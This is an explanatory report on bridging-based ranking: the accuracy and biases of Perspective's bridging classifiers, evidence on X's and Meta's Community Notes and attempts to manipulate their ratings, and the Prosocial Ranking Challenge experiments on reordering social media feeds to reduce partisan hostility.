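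*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* lists an AUC of 0.96 for respect, 0.95 for personal story, 0.91 for compassion, 0.88 for nuance, 0.87 for both curiosity and reasoning, and 0.86 for affinity. These are good results, but when an attribute is rare, software with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the comments it selects. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments are compassionate, and a developer picks a cut-off that catches 80% of them and wrongly accepts 15% of the rest, which is typical of an AUC of about 0.91. The software selects 400 compassionate comments and 1,425 others, so fewer than a quarter of its selections are correct. A stricter cut-off would raise that share but miss most of the compassionate comments. That may be acceptable in a feed, which has room for only a few posts at the top.

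A classifier can also do well in tests because the test comments contain the same mistakes as the training comments. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how this happened with Perspective's toxicity score. The model performed well on its test data, and Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels. Users then found that it marked harmless comments as toxic if they mentioned a race, religion or gender. A second check showed that most of the training comments containing such words were labelled toxic, so the model had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

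Even a perfect AUC would not show that a writer is sincere or that the person addressed feels respected, because raters judge how a comment looks to a stranger. Jigsaw's documentation gives "What did you mean by that?" as an example of a comment that might score 0.8 for seeking understanding. Between friends it is probably a request for an explanation, but in a quarrel it could be a threat. Perspective scores it the same in both cases because it receives the comment without the surrounding conversation.

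Readers also judge language differently. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Adjusting a toxicity classifier to individual readers improved its accuracy by 86% on average. The survey was about toxicity, but people probably don't agree much more about what counts as respectful.

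### What readers made of re-ranked comments

Saltz and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, tested whether ordinary readers notice when software ranks comments by these attributes. They recruited 500 US news readers and kept 460 after removing duplicate, rushed and faulty entries. Participants saw mock-ups of two comment sections from *The New York Times*, one under a list of New York's best restaurants and one under an opinion piece about political delusion. Each section showed ten comments. A control group saw comments in the site's usual order, newest first. The other groups saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness (which Jigsaw now calls reasoning), curiosity or personal stories. Participants scrolled for a minute or two while thinking aloud, then answered questions.

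Under the political article, two of the three rankings improved the ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the usual order.

| Average rating, political article | Scale | Usual order | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies | 1–5 | 4.53 | 4.14* | 4.16* |
| Others would treat me with respect | 1–4 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.07* |
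| The comments are informative | 1–4 | 2.13 | 2.69* | 2.65* |
| The information is trustworthy | 1–4 | 1.89 | 2.35* | 2.33* |
| The comments interest me | 1–4 | 2.21 | 2.63* | 2.59* |

The significant differences were between a third and just over half of a standard deviation, which is sizeable for such a small change. The hostility result is the least certain, because the ranking had no significant effect on hostility when Saltz and colleagues analysed both articles together. Readers of the constructive comments also thought the commenters were friendlier to Republican voters (2.62 against 2.24 on a five-point scale), but no ranking significantly changed how friendly commenters seemed to Democrats. None of the rankings made people significantly more likely to say they would read the comments on a similar article.

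Respect scores were low everywhere. Even in the best case, the average reader was "not very confident" of respectful treatment.

The restaurant article gave different results. Ranking by constructiveness or personal stories made the comments seem more informative, by about 0.3 points on the four-point scale, and nothing else changed significantly. Curious comments were of little use to people who wanted to know where to eat. A site that used one ranking for all its articles would probably annoy some readers.

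Each ranking produced only one list of ten comments per article, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ranking by curiosity from the effect of the particular comments it selected. The constructive comments were also unusually long, and some participants found them tiring. The control list was chronological rather than engagement-based, and nobody posted a comment or received a reply. The experiment is decent evidence that readers can tell the rankings apart, but it is much weaker evidence that they would treat each other better.

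Personal stories had no significant effect under the political article, where some readers took them as emotional or biased. However, the Polarization Research Lab summarizes a series of studies in which people respected political opponents more when those opponents argued from experience rather than facts, though participants had expected the opposite. The findings may be compatible, because the lab's studies measured how people regard a particular opponent, whereas Saltz and colleagues asked about a whole comment section, in which many of the stories may have come from the reader's own side.

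### Dialect and imitation

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity. They report that it too often flags African-American English, posts about LGBTQ+ life, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It misses hateful messages that rely on hints instead of slurs, and it sometimes mistakes replies that condemn hatred for hateful ones. Its accuracy also varies across languages. For example, one abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders can't explain these gaps because Jigsaw has not documented who its annotators were.

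The bridging attributes may also have such errors. A classifier that learned "reasoning" mostly from standard English might give the same argument a lower score in another dialect. One version of the feed in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* ranked posts by bridging attributes minus toxicity. A feed like this would push down posts in a dialect that the toxicity score over-flags, even if the other scores were fair. Developers could check for this by writing the same comments in both dialects and comparing the results.

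Kind wording is also easy to fake. Someone could write, "Thank you for sharing this, I can hear how much it matters to you. Sadly, people from your background rarely understand these questions." The first sentence sounds compassionate and respectful, but the second is an insult with no rude words. Some participants in the comment-ranking experiment noticed a milder version of this and dismissed top-scoring "curious" comments as rhetorical questions. The gap between wording and feeling is even clearer with chatbots, since Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* that chatbot replies to toxic messages tended to score higher for compassion.

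Diverse approval is harder to fake in this way, because the writer has to win over actual people on the other side. But imitation isn't always a failure. If politicians learned to write respectfully only because a feed rewarded it, readers would still see fewer insults. It would be worse if politicians kept the contempt and just added a polite opening. It's unclear which is more likely, since the people whose comments Saltz and colleagues ranked weren't trying to score well with a classifier.

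### After Perspective

As of early December 2026, Perspective API is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

Perspective has no direct successor. Detoxify, a popular open-source alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's toxicity data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, but it can change the underlying model without changing the model name that users specify. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, let developers write their own policy for what to flag. All of these tools look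 for harmful content, so none is a ready-made replacement for Perspective's bridging attributes.

Many sites will probably turn to general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users who ask about the shutdown are advised to do this. Developers can describe an attribute in a prompt, add the earlier messages in the conversation and ask the model for a score, so they no longer need thousands of labelled comments to start. One team in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether a post promotes trust, empathy or understanding across the political spectrum. This criterion is closer to the meaning of bridging than Jigsaw's seven attributes because it refers to the political divide.

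Speed is one drawback. Perspective returns a score in about a tenth of a second, whereas that team ran GPT-4o in advance on posts it had collected and used a smaller model to sort the live feed. Another drawback is that whoever writes the prompt now decides what "respect" means, and a small change to the prompt or the model can shift the scores without anyone noticing. Perspective's scores have also shifted between versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of text snippets with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic.

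Hartmann and colleagues recommend downloadable models with clear version numbers, and ask researchers to publish their prompts and settings. They also warn against using the same tool to build a model and to evaluate it. Developers used Perspective both to filter language models' training text and to grade the finished models, which made its mistakes hard to spot. Somebody who trains a chatbot to score well on a compassion classifier should therefore judge the result another way, preferably with human raters.

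After the shutdown, researchers won't be able to rerun experiments that relied on Jigsaw's scores, but the comments that Schmer-Galunder and colleagues labelled are public. Developers can use them to test a new classifier for compassion, curiosity, reasoning and respect, although the labels reflect the judgement of the same small, mostly liberal panel.

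## What has Community Notes shown about cross-partisan approval in practice?

Community Notes is probably the largest test of diverse approval on a live platform, and X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. The notes that readers see are mostly accurate and slow the spread of the posts they correct. But X displays only about one in ten of the notes people write, often after most readers have already seen the post.

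### From draft to display

Twitter began Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), X accepts people as contributors only if they have used the platform for six months or more, have confirmed a phone number and have not broken its rules. They choose which posts to annotate. According to X's developer documentation, a note can be at most 280 characters long and must link to a source, and the writer must classify the post as misleading or not misleading. Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, but people still rate the notes.

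Only notes that label a post misleading can appear. *Fact-check?* (2026) traces this rule to March 2022, when Twitter stopped giving a status to notes that labeled a post accurate, because raters often replied that the tweet didn't need a note. X later resumed scoring such notes but still doesn't let them earn "Helpful" status. Readers therefore can't tell a post that contributors have checked and found accurate from one that nobody has checked.

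Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X reruns the scoring every hour. Reaching the threshold of 0.40 on the main score is not enough. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by Stanford researchers and members of X's Community Notes team, describe several further checks:

| Check | How it works |
|---|---|
| Support from both sides | A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of the viewpoint scale. |
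| Very active raters | X recalculates the score without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that then scores too low must gather more ratings. |
| Coordinated raters | Software looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often, and may drop those ratings. |
| Invited raters | X recalculates the score using only ratings that it asked contributors for. If the two scores differ too much, it doesn't display the note. |

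A note that passes is held for a short time, usually 30 to 60 minutes, while more ratings come in. X then shows it under the post. Ratings continue after that, so the note can disappear or return as its status changes, until X locks the status two weeks after the note was created. According to X's help page, people who disagree with a note on their post can request additional review. X's staff cannot edit notes.

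### What Twitter's first tests found

Before making notes visible to everyone in the United States, Twitter surveyed users who were not Birdwatch contributors. Wojcik and colleagues report two main waves, with 7,387 people in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022. The survey randomly assigned respondents to three groups. One group saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and another saw the tweet with a note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. The third group also saw the tweet with the note, but rated how helpful the note was.

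In April, people who saw a note that the bridging algorithm had scored highly were 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The share of people who strongly disagreed with the claim rose from 29% to 44%.

Opinions of the notes themselves were less even. Overall, 64% of users found them helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. A note can evidently win approval from diverse contributors and still appeal much more to one party's ordinary voters than to the other's.

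Before adopting bridging, Birdwatch picked notes by supermajority, requiring 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In the December survey, notes chosen this way reduced agreement with the tweet's claim by 22%, while notes chosen by matrix factorization, the bridging method, reduced it by 41%. Democrats found the matrix-factorization notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen in simpler ways, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. This difference is consistent with bridging helping the side that an ordinary vote serves badly.

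But Twitter used the December results to choose among several algorithms, so the winning algorithm's margin was probably partly luck. The April survey couldn't confirm that margin because it included no supermajority notes. The advantage over plain voting therefore remains uncertain, and the 26% is the safer estimate of how much a good note changes belief.

Oddly, notes in the surveys made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim but had no significant effect on how accurate they said the tweet was. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people accept the correction but feel that the tweet still reflects some larger truth. For example, someone might accept that a photo of an overcrowded hospital is ten years old and still think the tweet is right about the health service.

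Twitter then ran an experiment on the live platform, randomly choosing which users could see notes. Those who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. This probably underestimates the effect, because Twitter's data misrecorded whether some people had seen a note. Twitter employees ran all of these tests, with US users and a small pool of early contributors, so the results may not apply to the much larger program X runs now.

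### Accuracy, speed and spread

Later research on accuracy is mostly favourable. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals rated 98% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined as accurate, and another in which Birdwatch notes agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than they disagreed. Vaccines are a relatively easy case, since contributors can link to established evidence. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) also cites encouraging experiments in which politically balanced groups of just twelve laypeople judged news headlines about as accurately as professionals, even on contentious political topics.

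Contributors do write false notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large crowd in Boston dated from 2017. The video was from an October "No Kings" protest. The bridging rule worked as intended, and X never approved the note. But screenshots of the draft, which can look like an approved correction, circulated anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz posted a tweet based on them.

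Laprevotte cites three studies in which notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. This effect is hard to estimate because posts that attract notes differ from other posts. In one approach, researchers combine several posts without notes into a stand-in that spread the same way as the real post until its note appeared. They then measure how far the two diverge. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but the results are consistent with Twitter's own from randomized testing.

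The trouble is the delay. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours between a post and its published note, while ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a median of more than 15 hours. The two figures are compatible if some notes are extremely late. By the time notes became visible, according to research that Laprevotte cites, posts had already received roughly 80% of their engagement. As a rough calculation, if a note halves the sharing that remains, it prevents only a tenth of the total:

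share of sharing prevented = 20% still to come × 50% reduction = 10%

This may be why another study cited by Laprevotte found that the program's gradual roll-out did little to reduce engagement with misinformation across the platform. Professional fact-checkers aren't necessarily faster. During the 2022 US midterms, the median institutional fact-check appeared four days after a false narrative first surfaced, although this doesn't measure the delay after an individual post.

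X has tried to publish notes faster. It began piloting a new scoring method in November 2025, a change that a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) attributes to criticism of the delays. A second model can now publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. Even so, Laprevotte found that the slowest tenth of a large set of notes published between November 2025 and August 2026 took more than 35 hours to appear.

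A faster system could also discourage people from posting falsehoods, if they expected a public correction. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users who wrote 29,049 misleading posts that received a visible note with users who wrote 28,886 similar posts whose notes never appeared. It found no detectable drop in later misleading posts among the corrected users. So far, the evidence suggests that notes inform readers but don't change the later behavior of the people corrected. The comparison can't show whether the program's existence makes everyone more careful.

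### Why so few notes appear

Between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data, or 10.7%. The obvious reason is disagreement, since a rule that requires support from both sides lets either side block a note. Mündges (2026) calls this a partisan veto in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* and argues that it routinely suppresses accurate notes on viral posts.

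In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false rumour that spread on X in June 2026. The rumour was that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. Contributors wrote fifty notes about it, but X displayed none of them because raters could not agree even on facts that anyone could verify.

But many notes fail because too few people rate them, rather than because raters disagree. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that met every other requirement of the main model but fell short of the 0.40 score. About a third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third. If X asked more people on both sides to rate these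 notes, it could publish some of them without weakening the bridging requirement.

The effort of checking a claim probably also affects whether it gets a note. *The Laziness of the Crowd* argues that raters avoid work, so a plausible falsehood may go without a note because checking it takes too long. If so, the system will be best at correcting crude falsehoods that readers could have spotted themselves. Low publication rates may also discourage contributors. In research that Laprevotte cites, people whose first note succeeded were much more likely to write another, although they may have been better or more motivated writers to begin with.

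Displaying a note can undo the agreement that led X to display it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, but 30.2% of those later lost the status needed for display. Ratings surged once a note became visible, with more support from people whose views were similar to the note writer's and more negative ratings from people with opposing views. Notes about politics or health were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential users and by left-leaning authors.

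Chuai and colleagues see it as a weakness that notes can lose support after more people see them, since a partisan backlash can remove an accurate note. A defender of the system could reply that such notes never had broad approval. Both can be true, depending on the note. The changes in ratings don't show whether the lost notes were accurate, so finding out how many deserved to stay would require checking the notes themselves.

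Requiring agreement has a clearer benefit for trust. It filters out notes that appeal to only one side, including notes that are correct but combative. In the December Birdwatch survey, the gain in perceived helpfulness was largest among Republicans, who have tended to be more suspicious of fact-checkers.

However, some of the trust in notes does not come from bridging. Experiments cited in *The Laziness of the Crowd* found that people trusted notes more than simple misinformation labels, mainly because notes explain what is wrong with a post. People did not generally trust community fact-checkers more. A professional fact-checker's explanation, displayed in the same place, might therefore earn much of the same trust without having to wait for two camps to agree.

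### The 2026 midterms on X

On 21 October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections. That figure is almost certainly a share of posts rather than distinct claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes it as a share of sampled posts. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), which carries the news agency AFP's account, reports that NewsGuard identified "dozens" of posts and that only 13 had notes. If those 13 make up the other 6.9%, the sample contained about 188 posts.

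The difference matters because many posts can repeat the same claim. NewsGuard's election tracker, last updated two days before the announcement, covered 27 false claims. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that the tracker had recorded these claims 382 times across 12 platforms, with 55% of the appearances on X. A widely copied rumour could account for dozens of posts in the 93.1%. If contributors had corrected only its most popular copy, most readers might have seen the correction even though the other copies still counted as failures.

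EconoTimes also points out that AFP did not explain the calculation. Without knowing how NewsGuard chose the posts, nobody can treat the result as the failure rate for all election falsehoods on X. The result also does not isolate the effect of bridging, since a post may lack a note because nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or raters disagreed. A different scoring rule would help only in the last two cases.

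According to Fortune (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 election (74%) displayed no accurate note. ISD examined popular false posts about two hurricanes in 2024 and found notes on only 10%. These groups chose their samples differently, so the rise from 74% to 93.1% does not establish that X got worse between elections. But all three counts suggest that notes miss most viral falsehoods.

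NewsGuard also found that Elon Musk, who owns X and has 241.5 million followers there, had promoted at least four false claims about the midterms without receiving a note on any of them. Musk has said that Community Notes can correct all users, including him. The four posts don't prove special treatment, since most other posts in the sample also had no note, but missing notes matter more on an account with so many followers.

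### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It adopted X's published algorithm. In *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta asks the Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions, for advice on expanding the program. According to the request, each note must include one link, and contributors cannot annotate adverts or private posts.

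By September 2026, Meta was reporting more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes. That is one note for every 28 contributors, which Mündges considers out of proportion. The ratio alone proves little, because bridging needs many raters, so contributors who only rate notes are still useful. The share of proposed notes that are published is more informative. Laprevotte puts it at 6%, lower than on X.

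Meta also reported that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges objects that seeing a note doesn't mean reading it, since the design hides part of the text behind a "more" link. A note also doesn't reduce the post's reach, whereas a "false" rating from a fact-checker used to. Professional fact-checks in the European Union led to labels on about 49 million pieces of content in 2025, nearly a thousand times the number of notes Meta counts.

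The comparison favors fact-checkers, because the EU is a bigger market and because software copies their labels onto every matching post, while contributors have to write and approve a separate note for each copy. Requiring separate notes is a design choice, since a platform could have both sides approve a correction once and then attach it to identical copies. It would need to avoid attaching the correction to jokes or to posts that debunk the claim.

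Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta had published in the month before the midterms. Mantzarlis used a language model to sort them by topic, checked 5% of the results by hand and agreed with 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes (1,669) concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had previously not allowed fact-checkers to flag, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact checks. Raters on both sides may approve of a note that corrects nothing, so cross-partisan approval doesn't guarantee that a system does the fact-checking it was meant to replace.

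Nobody outside Meta can calculate how many false election posts went without a note, or which rejected notes were accurate. Meta publishes a daily list of about 40 successful notes, and Mantzarlis found a fuller feed behind it, but neither includes failed notes or individual ratings. X releases all of this data, which is why most of the research is about X.

In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela. People can sign up as contributors, but the public can't see any notes yet, and fact-checkers continue to work. According to its *Community Notes* page, Meta plans to publish notes and move away from fact-checkers once it is confident the product works well. Mündges points out that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers. The Oversight Board has already called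 notes an inadequate replacement for fact-checking. Its list of factors for deciding where to expand the program includes safeguards in repressive human rights contexts.

### Attempts to manipulate the ratings

Some people have openly tried to get notes taken down. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the conspiracy account Shadow of Ezra posted a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim earned "helpful" status about three hours after the post. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and within about a day the note had lost that status. Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another had urged followers to rate notes.

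The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but doesn't prove it. Chuai and colleagues found that nearly a third of displayed notes disappeared, and there is no evidence that campaigns targeted most of them. To test whether the campaign worked, researchers would need to identify the ratings from Telegram subscribers and rerun the scoring without them.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated coordinated raters who voted against helpful notes from one targeted group. Once they made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every helpful note from that group without affecting other notes. Raters who misjudged notes indiscriminately did comparable damage in smaller numbers. On a platform with over a million raters, 20% would be more than 200,000 raters, but attackers who care about only one note don't need to influence the whole platform.

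Selvam and colleagues used real ratings from X to simulate the opposite danger, that a group might get a bad note approved by faking cross-partisan agreement. Among notes that scored below the median, a coordinated group could lift up to 10.7% over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The share was 31.6% among all notes scoring below 0.40, because many of these were already close to passing. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be lifted over the threshold with so few ratings.

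These figures cover only the core scoring model, without X's other safeguards, so the full system should be harder to manipulate. X has also responded by adding the comparison with invited raters described earlier. Attackers can't choose which notes X invites them to rate. If X invited 1% of contributors to rate a given note, a group would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into that sample. Four of the study's authors work on Community Notes, which gave them unusual access but also an interest in the outcome. The study includes no data on how often anyone had tried this on X, or how many attempts the new check had stopped.

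At present, blocking a note appears easier than forcing its publication. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0%. Laprevotte proposes publishing any note whose evidence from raters is at least as strong as that for several notes X has already published. This would have added 35,945 notes. Randomly sampled raters found these helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X selected. The change would also have cut the share of targeted notes the single account could suppress to 5.6%, but raised the share the five accounts could promote to 17.7%.

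## Does reordering social media feeds reduce hostility between parties?

Experiments suggest that some kinds of feed reordering make people slightly less hostile to the other party, by a point or two on a 100-point scale. The evidence is better for moving hostile posts down than for moving bridging posts up. None of the large experiments ranked a feed by real votes from users in both parties. Community Notes doesn't provide evidence on this question because it attaches corrections to posts without reordering the feed.

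### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues held a competition for feed rankings that might improve relations between Democrats and Republicans. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, they report testing three of the entries and two rankings they picked themselves, which used Jigsaw's bridging attributes. Jigsaw helped fund those two, and some of its staff co-wrote the study.

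Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, the extension collected up to 50 posts that the platform was about to show, sent the text to the team's server and displayed the list the server returned. For the control group, the server returned the posts in their original order after the same half-second delay, so slower loading can't explain any difference between the groups. Without such a tool, researchers usually need the platform's cooperation, which they rarely get, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research center at New York University.

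About 17,000 people installed the extension. The team analyzed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Of these, 2,729 had been randomly assigned to the platform's normal order and 1,312 to 1,444 to each of the five new rankings. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the November presidential election and just before the January inauguration.

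Stray and colleagues estimated effects by comparing how much each group changed. Suppose the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew by 3 points in the control group and by 1.5 points among people whose feeds used a new ranking. The estimated effect would be −1.5 points, even though both groups had become more polarized.

### How the five rankings chose posts

The simplest ranking averaged each post or comment's scores for six of the seven bridging attributes and put the highest averages first. The team left out the seventh, nuance, after finding that the classifier for it gave high scores mainly to long comments.

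Another version also demoted toxic posts:

score = bridging average − ½ × divisive rhetoric average − ½ × toxicity average

The measures of divisive rhetoric are fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxicity average covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

Suppose a post movingly describes losing a job, then calls the other party vermin. It might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.8 for toxicity. A dull, polite post about parking might score 0.2 for bridging and 0 for the other two. A feed that only promotes bridging attributes ranks the job post first. A feed that also subtracts half of the divisiveness and toxicity scores gives the job post 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.2 and ranks it below the parking post. In the experiment, both versions moved posts by an average of about 30% of the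 list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The ranking called Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts in each user's feed. It favored replacements that the language model GPT-4o had classified as ideologically surprising, such as a post reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also used posts the user would probably disagree with from sources the user usually agreed with, and the reverse. Filters removed conspiracy theories and posts written to provoke outrage.

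Diverse Approval used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate approval instead of counting it. The model rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post needed at least 3 for both parties, and the lower rating became its score, much like the maximin score. A post rated 3 and 4 passed with a score of 3, while one rated 5 and 2 failed. The system replaced the political posts in a feed with posts that passed, and added more if political posts made up less than 15% of the feed. The team did not systematically check the model's ratings against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans.

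Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organizations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, considered reliable. Half of the posts came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left-leaning and right-leaning ones, and they were matched to topics the user had been seeing. Inserted news could make up at most 15% of the posts in a user's feed in a day.

### A small drop in polarization

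Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization with an index that combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 points, fell by about 1.5.

Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the last four decades, so a 1.5-point reduction would undo two and a half years of growth and leave about 96% of the gap.

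The two results look inconsistent because the index averages two shifts in feeling, whereas the thermometer gap adds them. People with the new rankings felt about 0.025 standard deviations warmer toward the other party and 0.028 cooler toward their own, so roughly half of the improvement came from people liking their own side less. The combined index is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, but neither shift is significant alone, and the 1.5-point drop narrowly misses the threshold.

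Liking one's own party less isn't obviously progress, since a person who comes to despise both parties also has a smaller gap between their feelings toward each. But participants' trust in people generally rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that the rankings didn't only make them more cynical.

The team had publicly registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three of them changed: polarization, time on the platforms, and users' experience, which got slightly worse. Reordering the feeds had no significant effect on support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or political knowledge. The result for empathy is a little discouraging, because one would expect it to change along with polarization more than any other outcome.

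Testing ten outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If the rankings had no effects and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one would pass the 5% threshold. The polarization result has a p-value of about 0.02, and a strict correction for ten tests would require 0.005 or less. That correction is probably stricter than necessary, because four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization and the team had committed in advance to pooling them. Even so, another experiment could easily fail to repeat the result.

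The estimates for all five rankings pointed toward less polarization, but they are weaker evidence than five independent results would be. The team compared each ranking with the same control group of 2,729 people, so if that group had happened to grow unusually hostile, all five rankings would have appeared to reduce polarization.

### Did some rankings work better than others?

An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level. The ranges in the middle column follow from the published standard errors.

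| Ranking | Change in polarization index | Approximate 95% range | Change in user experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.077 to −0.011 | −0.068* |
| Promote bridging attributes, demote toxic posts | −0.042* | −0.075 to −0.009 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to +0.017 | −0.064* |
| Promote bridging attributes only | −0.015 | −0.052 to +0.022 | −0.025 |
| Diverse Approval (predicted by a model) | −0.011 | −0.046 to +0.024 | −0.010 |

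The two Jigsaw-based rankings both promote kind and thoughtful posts, but only one also demotes toxic ones. They differ by 0.027, with a margin of error of about 0.04 in either direction, even allowing for the shared control group. The ranking without demotion could be just as good, or slightly better. The same goes for Add News and Diverse Approval. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the rankings statistically, so the results don't show that promoting kind and thoughtful posts works only if the feed also demotes toxic ones.

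Picking the two best results from five also tends to exaggerate them, because which results rank highest depends partly on luck. When the team pooled the two Jigsaw-based rankings, as planned, the reduction was 0.029 and was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The result for Diverse Approval is very weak evidence about bridging based on real votes. GPT-4o-mini may have misjudged what Republicans or Democrats like, and the posts came from a list of politicians, news outlets and civic groups rather than being chosen for the approval they had won on the platform.

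University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a smaller experiment that did use real votes. Five hundred Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about topics such as religion and the regulation of social media. Another 1,000 people gave their views on the same topics before and after reading a feed of three posts. Posts that both sides had approved of brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. Posts that the reader's own side had approved of produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, though readers found those feeds more insightful. The experiment measured agreement about issues after three posts, so it doesn't show whether people would trust their opponents more after months of using such feeds.

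The success of Add News is hard to explain. Its designers wanted to make people better informed, but participants' scores on a quiz about recent headlines did not significantly improve. Perhaps sober news reports crowd out angrier posts about the same events. An earlier Facebook experiment found an effect of similar size, with the thermometer gap falling by about one point when people subscribed to news outlets from the other side.

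### Phones, dropouts and late starts

The extension worked only on computers. To qualify, people had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on one, so many still saw the platform's usual ranking most of the time, on their phones. Before the experiment, the median participant spent less than three minutes a day on Facebook and about 13 seconds a day on X on their computer. This limited exposure to the new rankings probably made the effects smaller.

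If so, heavier users should have changed more, but the pattern isn't clear. Among people who had not used X on their computers before the experiment, the reduction in polarization was 0.015 and not significant. But excluding only people who had used it for more than five minutes a week left the reduction at 0.027.

Only 3,739 participants, or 40%, completed the final survey, and 53% completed at least one of the two follow-ups. Dropout is most likely to bias the result when it differs between groups, for example if a new ranking drove away its angriest users. Completion rates were almost identical across groups, and a further check that accounted for demographics and initial polarization found no sign of a problem. The result also barely changed when the team altered how long people had to keep the extension to be counted.

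The dropout does limit how widely the result applies. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find its participants, 62% of whom leaned Democratic. People who will keep a research extension on their computer for five months in return for $10 may not react like everyone else.

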